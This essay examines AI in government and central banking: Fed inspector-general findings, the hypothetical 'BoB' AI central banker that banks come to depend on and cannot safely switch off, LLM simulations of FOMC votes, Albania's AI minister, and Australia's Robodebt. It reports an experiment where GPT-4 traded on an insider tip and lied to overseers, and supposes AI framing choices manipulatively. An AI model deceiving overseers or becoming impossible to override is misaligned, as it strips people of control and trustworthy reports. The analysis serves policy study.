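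Cook (2026), in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, warned that AI might put people out of work while the economy keeps growing, and that lower interest rates might then raise inflation without solving the unemployment. A model trained on decades in which rising unemployment usually meant weak demand could wrongly point to a rate cut. Cook also thinks that spending on data centres may have raised the neutral interest rate, which neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Taylor's formula fixes this rate at 2 per cent after inflation. If the neutral rate is really 2.5 per cent, the formula sets the policy rate half a point too low until someone changes the number.

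### What the inspector general has examined

US law bars the Government Accountability Office from auditing monetary policy, so much of the checking of the Board's AI falls to its Office of Inspector General, which is independent and reports to the Board and Congress. The office's *2025–2026 Major Management Challenges for the Board* (April 2025) included AI for the first time, ranking it ninth of ten challenges. The office found that the Board had no formal overall plan for investing in AI, and that most of the Board's AI work so far was research and testing with public data. The office based these conclusions on discussions with managers and general knowledge of the Board, not on an audit of any system.

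No audit of the Board's AI appears to have followed. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) for October 2025 to March 2026 lists none among its completed reviews of the Board, and the OIG's *Ongoing Work* lists none under way. *OIG Finds Cybersecurity, Governance Gaps in USDA AI Systems* (Jamison, 2026) reports on an AI audit at the Department of Agriculture.

The Federal Reserve OIG's work on information security is still relevant to the Board's AI controls, which depend partly on spotting unusual behaviour by staff. Its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) for April to September 2026 concludes that the Board "does not proactively or effectively identify and manage insider risks". It also describes a departing employee who may have taken classified FOMC information.

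In February 2026 the Federal Reserve OIG reported that users of OASIS, the platform where examiners document their supervision of the largest banks, could see more confidential information than their assignments seemed to justify. The Board's inventory includes an AI search tool for OASIS, not yet deployed at the time, that would find documents a keyword search might miss. If the Board introduces the tool before narrowing access, staff will more easily come across documents they have no reason to read. The OIG has put off further work on OASIS until the Board deals with the access problem.

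## The argument over letting an AI set central bank policy

The Bank of England, the ECB and the Federal Reserve all leave the vote on interest rates to people. Jon Danielsson and Robert Macrae of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada, economists who study financial crises, doubt that keeping people formally in charge will be enough. They argue that a central bank could lose control to an AI without deciding to hand it over, and they make the case with an imaginary machine called BoB, the Bank of England Bot.

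### How BoB gets promoted

BoB, a hypothetical AI central banker, appears as early as Danielsson's (2019) slides, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence as a central banker* has the fullest version of the story. BoB starts with routine work such as gathering data and forecasting. It does this well and costs less than staff, so the bank gives it more tasks. Its results are excellent on 999 days out of 1,000, but in a crisis it does something no person would do.

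The economists' example of such behaviour is EURISKO, a program that won a naval war game in the 1980s by sinking its own slowest ships, which made the rest of the fleet faster. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, add that the organisers changed the rules after each of its three victories and finally told its creator to stay away. They could do that because nobody depended on EURISKO, whereas the bank depends on BoB. Turning BoB off might bring down the systems it runs.

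As premises and a conclusion, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI does routine central bank work well, and more cheaply than people.
2. Managers who see it succeed give it harder and more important work.
3. As the bank comes to rely on the AI, it stops maintaining other ways to do that work.
4. Sooner or later the AI has a task it does badly, most likely in a crisis.
5. Therefore the AI will fail at a moment when the bank can no longer safely switch it off.

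Nobody in this story makes an obvious mistake. Each promotion is reasonable given BoB's record so far, but the record comes from easier work.

Danielsson and Uthemann think that a central bank that plans to use AI only for advice will not be able to keep to that plan. Suppose a model predicts on a Sunday night that three banks will fail unless another bank gets £20 billion by morning. The staff have no other model and too little time to retrace the analysis. The governor may legally refuse, but would be risking the banking system on a hunch. "In effect, AI becomes the decision-maker," Danielsson and Uthemann write. They add that an AI might learn to present every choice as one between a sensible option and a disaster, as human advisers sometimes do.

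This argument is convincing for an adviser that nobody can check, but not every adviser is like that. The ECB's staff, for example, still make their own inflation forecast to compare with their machine-learning model's. Danielsson and Uthemann similarly recommend using several AI systems from different vendors, trained on different data. They worry about what happens when the systems disagree, but the governor would then at least know that there was something to decide.

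### Why routine supervision is easier than a crisis

Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann expect AI to be good at microprudential supervision, the day-to-day checking of individual banks, because data is plentiful, the rules change slowly, and most mistakes are easy to fix. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2021) describes the ideal task for AI as one with a single decision-maker, a fixed goal, known rules and a limited set of moves. The economists expect AI to do worse the further a task is from this ideal.

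Financial crises give an AI little data to learn from. The typical rich country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, so a supervisor with 40 years of national data has, on average, less than one crisis to study. Data from other countries help, but many of those countries had the same crisis in 2008. Crises also differ in their details. Much of the damage in 2008 came through risky mortgages that banks had packaged into complex securities, and supervisors only learned afterwards which figures they should have been collecting.

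The goal is also unclear, because "keep the financial system stable" does not specify which banks a program should save or who should pay. In a bad crisis, ministers, central bankers and lawyers work that out together, and may change the law as they go. Sometimes they try something new, as Sweden's central bank did in 1992 when it separated failing banks' good assets from their bad ones.

People also adapt to whatever rule the authorities use. Workers and firms did so when governments tried to use higher inflation to lower unemployment, and a supervisory AI would face the same problem. If BoB flagged every bank with more than 30 per cent of its assets in property loans, banks would stop at 29 per cent and take the same risk some other way. Adding randomness to BoB's decisions would make them harder to game, but supervisors are supposed to treat banks predictably and fairly.

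Most of these problems also affect people, which leaves a gap in this part of the argument. The VoxEU column accepts that human supervisors also miss dangers nobody has thought of. A later paper, *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025), claims only that AI has no intrinsic advantage over people here. That is a reason not to expect AI to prevent crises, but not a reason to think people would do better. However, people have the legitimacy to spend public money and bend the rules in a crisis, and AI would not gain that legitimacy by becoming more capable.

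### The six criteria, applied to interest rates

The BoB argument is mainly about financial stability. The VoxEU column raises few concerns about monetary policy, where it predicts that AI will collect data, make forecasts and brief the committee at much lower cost. It does not discuss whether an AI should set the rate.

Danielsson and Uthemann's 2023 paper approaches that question with six criteria for judging a use of AI. They rate tasks from fraud checks to global crises, but not interest rate decisions. In the table below, the ratings for compliance checks are theirs, and the last column applies the same criteria to a rate-setting committee.

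| Criterion | Question | Checking banks' compliance | Setting an interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Is there enough to learn from? | Ample | Many monthly figures, but few recessions or inflation surges |
| Mutability | Do the rules change in response to events? | Very low | Low for the inflation target, higher for the strategy |
| Objectives | Can people give the AI a clear goal? | Clear | Mostly clear, until inflation and employment call for opposite moves |
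| Authority | Who would decide without AI? | One official | A committee |
| Responsibility | Can a person answer for the damage? | Mostly clear | Clear while named members vote |
| Consequences | How bad are mistakes? | Small | Moderate to severe, and only partly correctable at the next meeting |

Compliance checking suits AI on all six criteria. Setting interest rates falls somewhere in the middle, depending on the year. In a calm quarter it resembles routine forecasting, which Danielsson and Uthemann consider fairly suitable for AI, but in the autumn of 2008 it was part of managing a crisis.

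This suggests a compromise in which an AI sets interest rates in calm times and people take over in a crisis. But someone would have to recognize that a crisis had begun, and the committee would resume setting rates when the job was hardest, after years without practice. The six criteria do not settle whether that risk is worth taking, because they are not weighted and a task can meet five of them but fail the sixth.

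### Three replies

Central bankers such as the ECB's Piero Cipollone and the Fed's Christopher Waller reply that people make the decisions and will continue to do so. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, calls promises always to keep a human in the loop "usually not credible" as long as AI saves a lot of money. This prediction about institutions is more convincing for commercial banks, which lose business to faster rivals, than for a central bank, which has no rivals. Still, Waller has told staff that using AI is not optional, and the Bank of England let its forecasting models deteriorate under pressure from quarterly deadlines alone. Both cases make the first steps towards BoB more plausible, though neither proves that it is coming.

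Another reply is to divide the work between people and AI. In *Comparing minds and machines*, a Bank of England working paper, Buckmann, Haldane and Hüser compare how people and AI make decisions and look for partnerships that use the strengths of both. They see advantages in AI, such as processing large datasets quickly. But they oppose letting it supervise financial firms autonomously or run the firms' own risk management, according to Central Banking's *Haldane warns against blind trust in AIs*. They and the inventors of BoB agree on where AI's role should end, but disagree about whether a partnership can keep AI within that limit. That depends on whether the human partner can still do the work alone.

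The boldest reply is that an AI might be more consistent than a committee, whose vote can depend on who has rotated onto it and who argues well that day. An auditor could rerun a program's decision with inflation half a point lower and see whether the rate changed, which nobody can do with a committee of twelve people. A policy rule has this advantage in full, but language models have less of it because they can give different answers to the same question. Consistency is also a drawback when a model is wrong, since it may repeat the same error at every meeting, whereas twelve people tend to be wrong in different ways.

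Danielsson and Uthemann have moved towards supporting more automation. In the 2025 paper they argue that when AI systems run the banks' trading, a panic that used to take days could take minutes or hours, so a central bank that waits for human approval will be too late. Banks that expect it to be late also have a reason to run sooner. They therefore want emergency lending that starts automatically when a market indicator crosses a set threshold. This fits their earlier warning, because anyone can read a threshold and test it in advance. They also think central banks will probably need AI that chooses interventions strategically, which is much harder to reconcile with the story of BoB.

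### What recent progress has changed

Some of the older claims about what AI cannot do no longer hold. In 2019 Danielsson's slides described AI as unable to reason about things it had not seen. His December 2025 slides open with a Google system that spent two days on a problem about drug-resistant bacteria that researchers at Imperial College had worked on for years. It produced five hypotheses, all valid and one of them new. The slides also describe a DeepSeek model that took 12 seconds to build its own economic model and estimate the effect of 25 per cent US tariffs on Canada. It estimated that GDP would fall by 4 per cent, while the Bank of Canada's estimate was 6 per cent. The model's range was 1 to 8 per cent, so the example is better evidence of speed than of accuracy. Danielsson still lists intuition as something AI is not good at, but the bacteria example makes that claim harder to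 defend.

The idea that BoB would be stuck with a fixed objective is also outdated, because people can now give a language model new instructions in ordinary language halfway through a task. When Danielsson and Uthemann asked ChatGPT whether admirals may sink their own ships, it gave a sensible answer, though they suspect that EURISKO was in its training data. But a model that can state a rule may still break it. They cite an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal tip. The model traded on the tip and lied about it to its overseers.

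Better AI does not fix the shortage of crises to learn from, or stop banks from changing their behaviour once they know how the supervisor works. AI explanations have improved, but Danielsson warns that the reasons an AI gives after a decision are incomplete and often wrong.

Progress also makes the early steps of the argument more likely. The better BoB is, the faster managers will promote it and the less reason they will have to pay for a backup. A BoB built today would probably not make a mistake as obvious as sinking its own ships. The greater danger is that it would make a subtler mistake and nobody left at the bank could confidently overrule it.

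### Language models that play the Federal Reserve

Several research groups have tested whether language models can reproduce the FOMC's decisions. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulates a committee with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One agent reads the odds of a rate change from the futures market, and another drafts three options. Three "members", modelled on types of past FOMC participants, then study economic data and the Beige Book, the Fed's collection of reports on regional business conditions, before debating and voting. The best version matched the FOMC's decisions at 15 of its 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024. At the remaining meeting, it got the direction right but missed the size by a quarter of a percentage point.

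That is less impressive than it sounds. The FOMC left rates unchanged at nine of the 16 meetings, so a program that always predicted "hold" would have scored 56 per cent. The simplest version of FedSight matched 14 meetings, and all the refinements together added one more. The agents also saw policymakers' published rate forecasts and the market's odds two days before each meeting, when traders have usually worked out what is coming. FedSight beat a linear regression and a random forest, but Hou and colleagues do not report how often the market's favourite alone would have been right.

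The model's training data could also have included some of the answers. OpenAI says GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023. Six of the 16 meetings came before that, including all four rate rises. In a further test on 2018, FedSight got every meeting right, but the training data could have covered all of them. Hou and colleagues reply that agents set up to deliberate did better than models relying on what they had learned in training. This does not rule out recall, because a long discussion of a meeting may also help a model retrieve information about it from training. Recording predictions before meetings take place would rule it out.

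In *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025) set a harder test. They took 60 meetings from 2000 to 2025 and left out those where the decision was the same as the one before or after. Their seven agents ran on the smaller GPT-4o-mini and predicted each decision two weeks ahead from the Beige Book, unemployment, inflation and recent rates, without market odds.

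| Actual decision | Predicted raise | Predicted hold | Predicted cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise (15 meetings) | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Hold (30 meetings) | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Cut (15 meetings) | 0 | 11 | 4 |

The agents got 31 of the 60 right, one more than a program that always answered "hold", although they never mistook a cut for a raise. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of FedSight's accuracy came from easy meetings and market odds. Newer models might do better on both tests, but their training data also covers more past meetings.

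The agents cast 234 of their 420 votes for holding rates before debate and 296 after it. Takano and colleagues' own figures thus show that debate increased the bias towards holding, although they conclude that it reduces the bias. Debate improved the overall score, perhaps because it removed some wild guesses, but it also reduced the votes for lowering rates from 51 to 28, when a quarter of the meetings had ended in a cut.

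Even a perfect score would not show that an AI could do the committee's job, because the tests measure agreement with the FOMC, not whether the FOMC was right. In 2021 the Fed kept rates near zero while inflation climbed, and an AI that copied it perfectly would have raised rates just as late.

A matching vote also doesn't show why the agent chose it. FedSight writes a policy statement after each vote, and Hou and colleagues measure how closely the text resembles the real one. The version with the best predictions scored slightly lower on this measure than the simplest version. An agent that had only followed the market's odds could still write a fluent paragraph about the labour market. A better check would be to change the inflation figure, leave the odds alone and see whether the vote changes.

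Some of FedSight's inputs would also be poor justifications for a rate decision. One is the president's party, which may help predict the decision but which no Fed chair could cite to Congress as a reason for it.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced what he called the world's first AI minister, Diella, which had been a chatbot on the government's services website. He said Diella would help award public contracts and that tenders would become "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

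Diella received no legal powers. The Albanian Government lists Rama as responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry. Rama later said that "Diella does not make decisions", according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real role in decisions.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the presidential decrees that mention Diella. The court rejected the petition on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. It found that the members had no standing to bring part of the case, and that the decrees addressed only the prime minister and so were not general rules it could review. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the court did not rule that the arrangement was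 constitutional. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

The court also said that Diella is a software platform without legal personality, and that using such a tool cannot create, transfer or replace a public power. Whoever legally holds the power stays accountable for what the system does, according to 24-ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026). Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that institutions must be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

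Unlike Diella, which got its title before it had done the work, BoB would do more and more of the work without ever needing a title. The court's principles deal well with a machine presented as an office-holder. They would help less with BoB, because the governor would remain legally accountable for advice that nobody at the bank could check. The duty to keep a system suspendable addresses this problem more directly, but only if the institution can still work without the system.

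The people who run Diella are a more immediate concern. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built it of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone by August 2026. The tenders in question do not include Diella's own development, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). But even if the program itself cannot be bribed, whoever controls it can influence which bids it favours.

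The government has since become more cautious. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has spoken of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. Rama has announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on tenders alongside Diella. He said that, contrary to the original plan, the process will not stay closed inside Diella, and that losing bidders will be able to check every page by hand (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*).

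## Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debts

Australia used an automated system called Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to claim back welfare payments, and wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing the government money. The system divided a person's yearly income by the number of fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. It involved no AI, unlike the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a machine-learning model helped pick out families for investigation. The false accusations happened even though anyone with a pocket calculator could have checked Robodebt's work, whereas the imaginary BoB is dangerous because nobody at the bank can check its work.

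### How averaging created a debt

Australia pays income support fortnightly. Under the Social Security Act 1991, each payment depends on what a person actually earned in that fortnight, so someone who had a good job until December can still get help in January. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, had records of the income recipients had declared for each fortnight. It could also get the income employers had reported to the tax office, often as a single figure for the whole year.

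A Royal Commission later investigated the scheme, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints its overview. Robodebt averaged the income an employer had reported over the period of employment and assumed that the recipient had earned that average every fortnight. If the average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the department claimed back the difference.

Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses the job and receives benefits from January to June. Australia's tax year starts in July, so the employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The system spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, which puts A$1,000 in each, including the 13 for which the person truthfully declared no income. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. A person with an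 income of A$1,000 would qualify for only A$50, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. The department could add a 10 per cent "recovery fee", bringing the bill to A$6,435, even though the person owes nothing.

If the employer had reported that the job ended in December, the system would have divided A$26,000 by 13 and got the right answer, but employers only had to specify the tax year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially at risk of this error because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

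### The checks that the department removed

The department had compared its records with tax data for years. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes the older process. Richard Glenn was the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and compliance officers investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, used legal powers to get pay records from the employer.

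Robodebt treated a discrepancy as sufficient evidence of a debt, where previously it had been a reason to investigate. The system sent the recipient a letter asking them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or could not supply fortnightly figures, the system averaged their income and raised the debt. The department stopped checking with employers. It planned 866,857 reviews covering three past years, which would have taken officers 43 years at their old pace, so the expected savings depended on conducting the reviews without officers.

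This left recipients to check the debts themselves, with almost none of the information they needed. The debts went back up to five years, but the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and nobody warned people that if they confirmed the annual figure, the system would average it. The staff who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance team's telephone number to push people online.

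Many recipients never knew they had anything to review, because the letters went to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer used. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. According to the department's figures, 99,404 people had a debt based on averaging by 27 January 2017, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

Even a recipient with good records could be billed too much. Glenn describes Ms D, who had payslips, a diary of her hours and a tax return, but could not work out how to enter her fortnightly earnings. The system billed her A$2,203.24. She asked online for a reassessment and, by her account, got a text message at 2 am the next day confirming the debt. She then took her payslips to a Centrelink office and asked again, and a specialist recalculated the debt as A$332.21.

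Staff could do little more about the error than correct one debt at a time, after the person had complained and produced evidence. Call centre staff had instructions to send people back to the website first. In another of Glenn's cases, a staff member spent 47 minutes on the phone with a Mr J, concluded that there seemed to be an error and told him he did not need to do anything. Two days later he received a letter demanding payment.

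There was also little record of the corrections. The department counted few complaints, and Glenn thought this might be because reassessments had settled many cases that nobody recorded as complaints. Similarly, manual adjustments at the Bank of England improved a forecast but made the model's faults harder to see.

The Royal Commission later recommended that staff be able to give feedback in an "open and consultative environment". In *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, Neilson (2026) reports that an employee of Services Australia, the department's successor, alleges she was mistreated for taking part in the Commission.

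### Legal advice that did not reach Cabinet

Lawyers identified the central problem before the scheme existed. When the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its in-house lawyers about the proposal in late 2014, they advised that entitlement under the law depended on actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with this. A February 2015 memorandum reported the department's view that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed it and agreed that the two departments should work on the legal changes.

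Less than two weeks later, the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015. Its members had not heard of averaging, so they could hardly ask for the reasons behind it. The Royal Commission observed that a law to permit averaging would have had to change people's entitlements years after the fact, and that Parliament and the public would certainly have resisted it.

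### What the Ombudsman asked

From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, and by Christmas newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts. The Ombudsman's office opened an inquiry in January 2017 and asked Social Services for its legal advice.

The department sent a new opinion that one of its lawyers had written after the inquiry began. In it, the lawyer wrote that Human Services could rely on averages "as a last resort" but cited no statute or court case. When the Ombudsman's office pressed for earlier advice, the department sent the 2014 opinion and said the old objection no longer applied because Human Services had since changed the scheme to let recipients correct the figures. But the scheme had always included that step, and a chance to correct an average does not make it evidence of what someone earned.

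In an April 2017 report, Glenn criticised the letters, the website and the planning, but declared the debts accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". By that standard, any debt calculated correctly from wrong figures counts as accurate, including the bill in the example above.

Glenn also rejected the claim that the system had an error rate of 20 per cent. That figure was the share of people who turned out to owe nothing after they explained the discrepancy, and it was about the same under the old process. He was right that it was not an error rate, but the real rate could easily have been higher. The 20 per cent would have excluded Ms D, because she still owed A$332, and anyone who never saw the letter. The department admitted that it had not modelled how many debts were likely to be too high. Glenn suggested that it test a large sample, but it would have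 been better to do this two years earlier.

A draft of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 report addressed the scheme's legality, but Human Services persuaded the office to leave the question out of the published version. The Royal Commission found that the investigation "did more harm than good", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, because the scheme's supporters could use it to defend the scheme. Human Services again persuaded the office not to mention legality in its follow-up report, which found "significant progress" on the 2017 recommendations (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019). Groves (2025), a legal scholar, notes that the Ombudsman's failure has received relatively little attention, although the office had two chances to expose the scheme.

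### Senators and tribunal members

A Senate committee held its own inquiry and reported adverse findings in June 2017. When critics questioned the scheme's legality, ministers and officials pointed to the Ombudsman's report, although the Ombudsman had not answered that question. The senators had asked for reasons and were in effect referred to that report instead.

The final report of a later Senate inquiry, *Accountability and justice* (Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs, 2022), still listed as unanswered the questions of when the government had learned that the scheme was unsound and why it had carried on. One section deals with "the deliberate withholding of information". Government senators dissented, and the majority called for a Royal Commission, which could compel evidence.

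Recipients who managed to appeal took their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn decisions by federal agencies. Several tribunal members set debts aside because an average could not, on its own, prove what anyone had earned. Human Services had to stop averaging if it accepted this reasoning, and the government could appeal to the tribunal's higher level if the department disagreed. Instead, the department recalculated the debts of the people who had won and kept averaging everyone else's income. The first-level rulings were not public, so other recipients could not cite them.

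In mid-2018 Human Services finally referred one such ruling to Social Services, which asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August the firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit the method. Nobody acted on the draft or had it finalised, and the scheme ran for another 15 months.

### The court cases that ended the scheme

In 2019 two recipients, Masterton and Amato, took their debts to the Federal Court. In Masterton's case, government lawyers warned the Department of Human Services in March that it had no legal basis for treating an average as income. The department chose to find other evidence and reduce the debt to zero, hoping this would end the case, instead of defending averaging and getting a ruling.

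It did, however, follow its lawyers' suggestion to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. He advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had reported. The in-house lawyers had given similar advice almost five years earlier. The government settled the Amato case, and the court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts based on tax data alone.

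The court succeeded where the others had failed partly because the government could not satisfy it with an assurance. The Ombudsman could only recommend changes, the senators could only criticise, and the tribunal could only correct individual debts. A Federal Court ruling on averaging would have applied to every debt, and the department could have avoided a ruling only by continuing to cancel the debts of people who sued.

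### What a human reviewer could have cured

From July 2015, before the online system was ready, staff applied the new method by hand to 100,000 discrepancies, according to Glenn. This provides a rough test of whether more human involvement would have saved the scheme. Where staff relied on averages alone, the debts had no better legal basis than the ones the computer raised later. An officer who checked the arithmetic in the example against the department's rules would have found it correct. Having a person review each debt would therefore not have made the scheme lawful. Someone with the authority to stop the scheme had to ask once whether the rule itself was legal.

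Human checks would still have prevented a great deal of harm. An officer with the old powers could have phoned the employer, learned that the job ended in December and closed the file. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the damage. Ms C, one of the people in Glenn's report, wrote to a minister about suicidal thoughts while a debt collector was pursuing her for A$4,386. An officer later recalculated her debt as A$508.

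Reviewers could also have warned Human Services before the launch. Recalculating 500 of its 2015 debts from payslips would have shown how often averaging was wrong and by how much. But the department already knew by then that Social Services thought the scheme needed new legislation, and it later continued despite press reports and tribunal rulings, so another warning might not have stopped it.

### The Royal Commission, the refunds and the settlements

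A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former judge. Its July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, and that the government should have dropped or drastically changed it then. Ministers instead attacked the scheme's critics in the media.

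By the time of the report, the government had refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and written off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had also settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The court approved the settlement in June 2021. It was worth A$112 million including legal costs, which group members received as interest, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

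The claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement in September 2024, after the Royal Commission had reported. A year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, and the Federal Court approved this on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The compensation averages A$3,800 for each of the roughly 125,000 people who have registered. The lawyers expect to make the simpler, fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

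The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost of Robodebt at more than A$2.4 billion.

### Who answered for it

The Royal Commission referred Morrison and five former officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its report. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate. Its inspector then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A former High Court judge reconsidered the referrals and recommended an investigation.

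The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. These findings help explain the failures of Cabinet and the Ombudsman, though the Ombudsman's office did have two contradictory legal opinions.

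The other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed this as a rejection of the Royal Commission's key findings about him. Nobody will be prosecuted as a result of the investigation, because criminal courts cannot legally use the key admissions witnesses made in it. All its hearings were private.

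### Australia's law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of which concern automation directly. The first is that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, in which people can seek a review, agencies explain in plain language how a system works, and independent experts can examine its rules and algorithms. The second is that it consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit such systems. Others address the checks that failed. For example, Cabinet proposals should include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and the tribunal's successor should publish important first-level rulings on social security.

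Services Australia reports that the government has accepted, at least in principle, "all 56 recommendations". That count appears to omit the last item on the Commission's list, the only one without a number, which would repeal the exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information law.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission considers the recommendations on budget proposals and on cooperation with the Ombudsman implemented, and made none of its own. There has been less progress on automation. When the commission's findings came out in March 2026, independent MP Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) still called for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

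Outsiders often cannot tell where such systems are in use. In October 2025 the Australian Information Commissioner's office searched the public information of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. Only four, including Services Australia, disclosed that they do so, and none had published a policy on it, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

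One of the other agencies says it does not use AI without human oversight, yet its online portal calculates fees automatically. The statement can still be true, because a fee calculator need not be AI. The Information Commissioner's office therefore wants agencies to disclose every type of automated decision-making, from simple calculators to machine learning. A disclosure duty limited to AI would not have covered Robodebt. The US safeguards for high-impact AI would not have covered it either, because they exclude systems that only follow rules written by people.

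## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

The obvious remedy after Robodebt is to have officers check the program's output. How much this helps depends on how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The evidence on that is mixed, and in some circumstances reviewers make the results worse.

### When checking adds errors

Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers check every case, correct 30 per cent of the wrong decisions, which is 150, and miss the other 350. They also override 3 per cent of the 9,500 correct decisions, which creates 285 new errors. After the review there are 635 errors instead of 500.

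Overriding even 3 per cent of correct decisions can add more errors than the reviewers remove, because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. The reviewers reduce errors only if they are more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one. In this example they are ten times as likely, which shows real skill but not enough to reduce errors.

The table shows the same reviewers working with three different systems.

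| System's errors in 10,000 cases | Errors corrected | New errors from overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 600 | 240 | 1,640 |
| 500 | 150 | 285 | 635 |
| 100 | 30 | 297 | 367 |

The reviewers improve the worst system's results but more than triple the best system's errors. If an office upgrades its software, the same review that used to help could therefore become harmful. In practice, reviewers might override a better system less often, but they would then probably catch fewer of its remaining errors too.

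An error count treats all errors as equally bad, but some may be worse than others. If the system's errors leave children in danger and the reviewers' errors lead to unnecessary home visits, an office might accept 285 visits to find 150 children.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and warn that reviewers can introduce their own inaccuracies and biases. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) thinks that just including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

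### Poland's job centres

In 2014 Poland gave its job centres, in almost 350 towns and cities, a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. It used 24 pieces of information. Clerks collected eight at registration, including age, gender and disability, and the rest in an interview at the computer. The questions sounded open-ended, but the clerk had to match each answer to one on a list. The question about what mainly kept the person from returning to work had 22 permitted answers.

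A person's profile determined what help they could apply for. Profile I was for the few people likely to find a job quickly by themselves. Profile II covered about two-thirds of the unemployed and received most of the resources. Profile III covered around 30 per cent, including people with chronic illnesses, disabilities or addictions, and in practice the job centres had little to offer this group.

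The government intended the profile as advice, and the software let clerks reject it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicate they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

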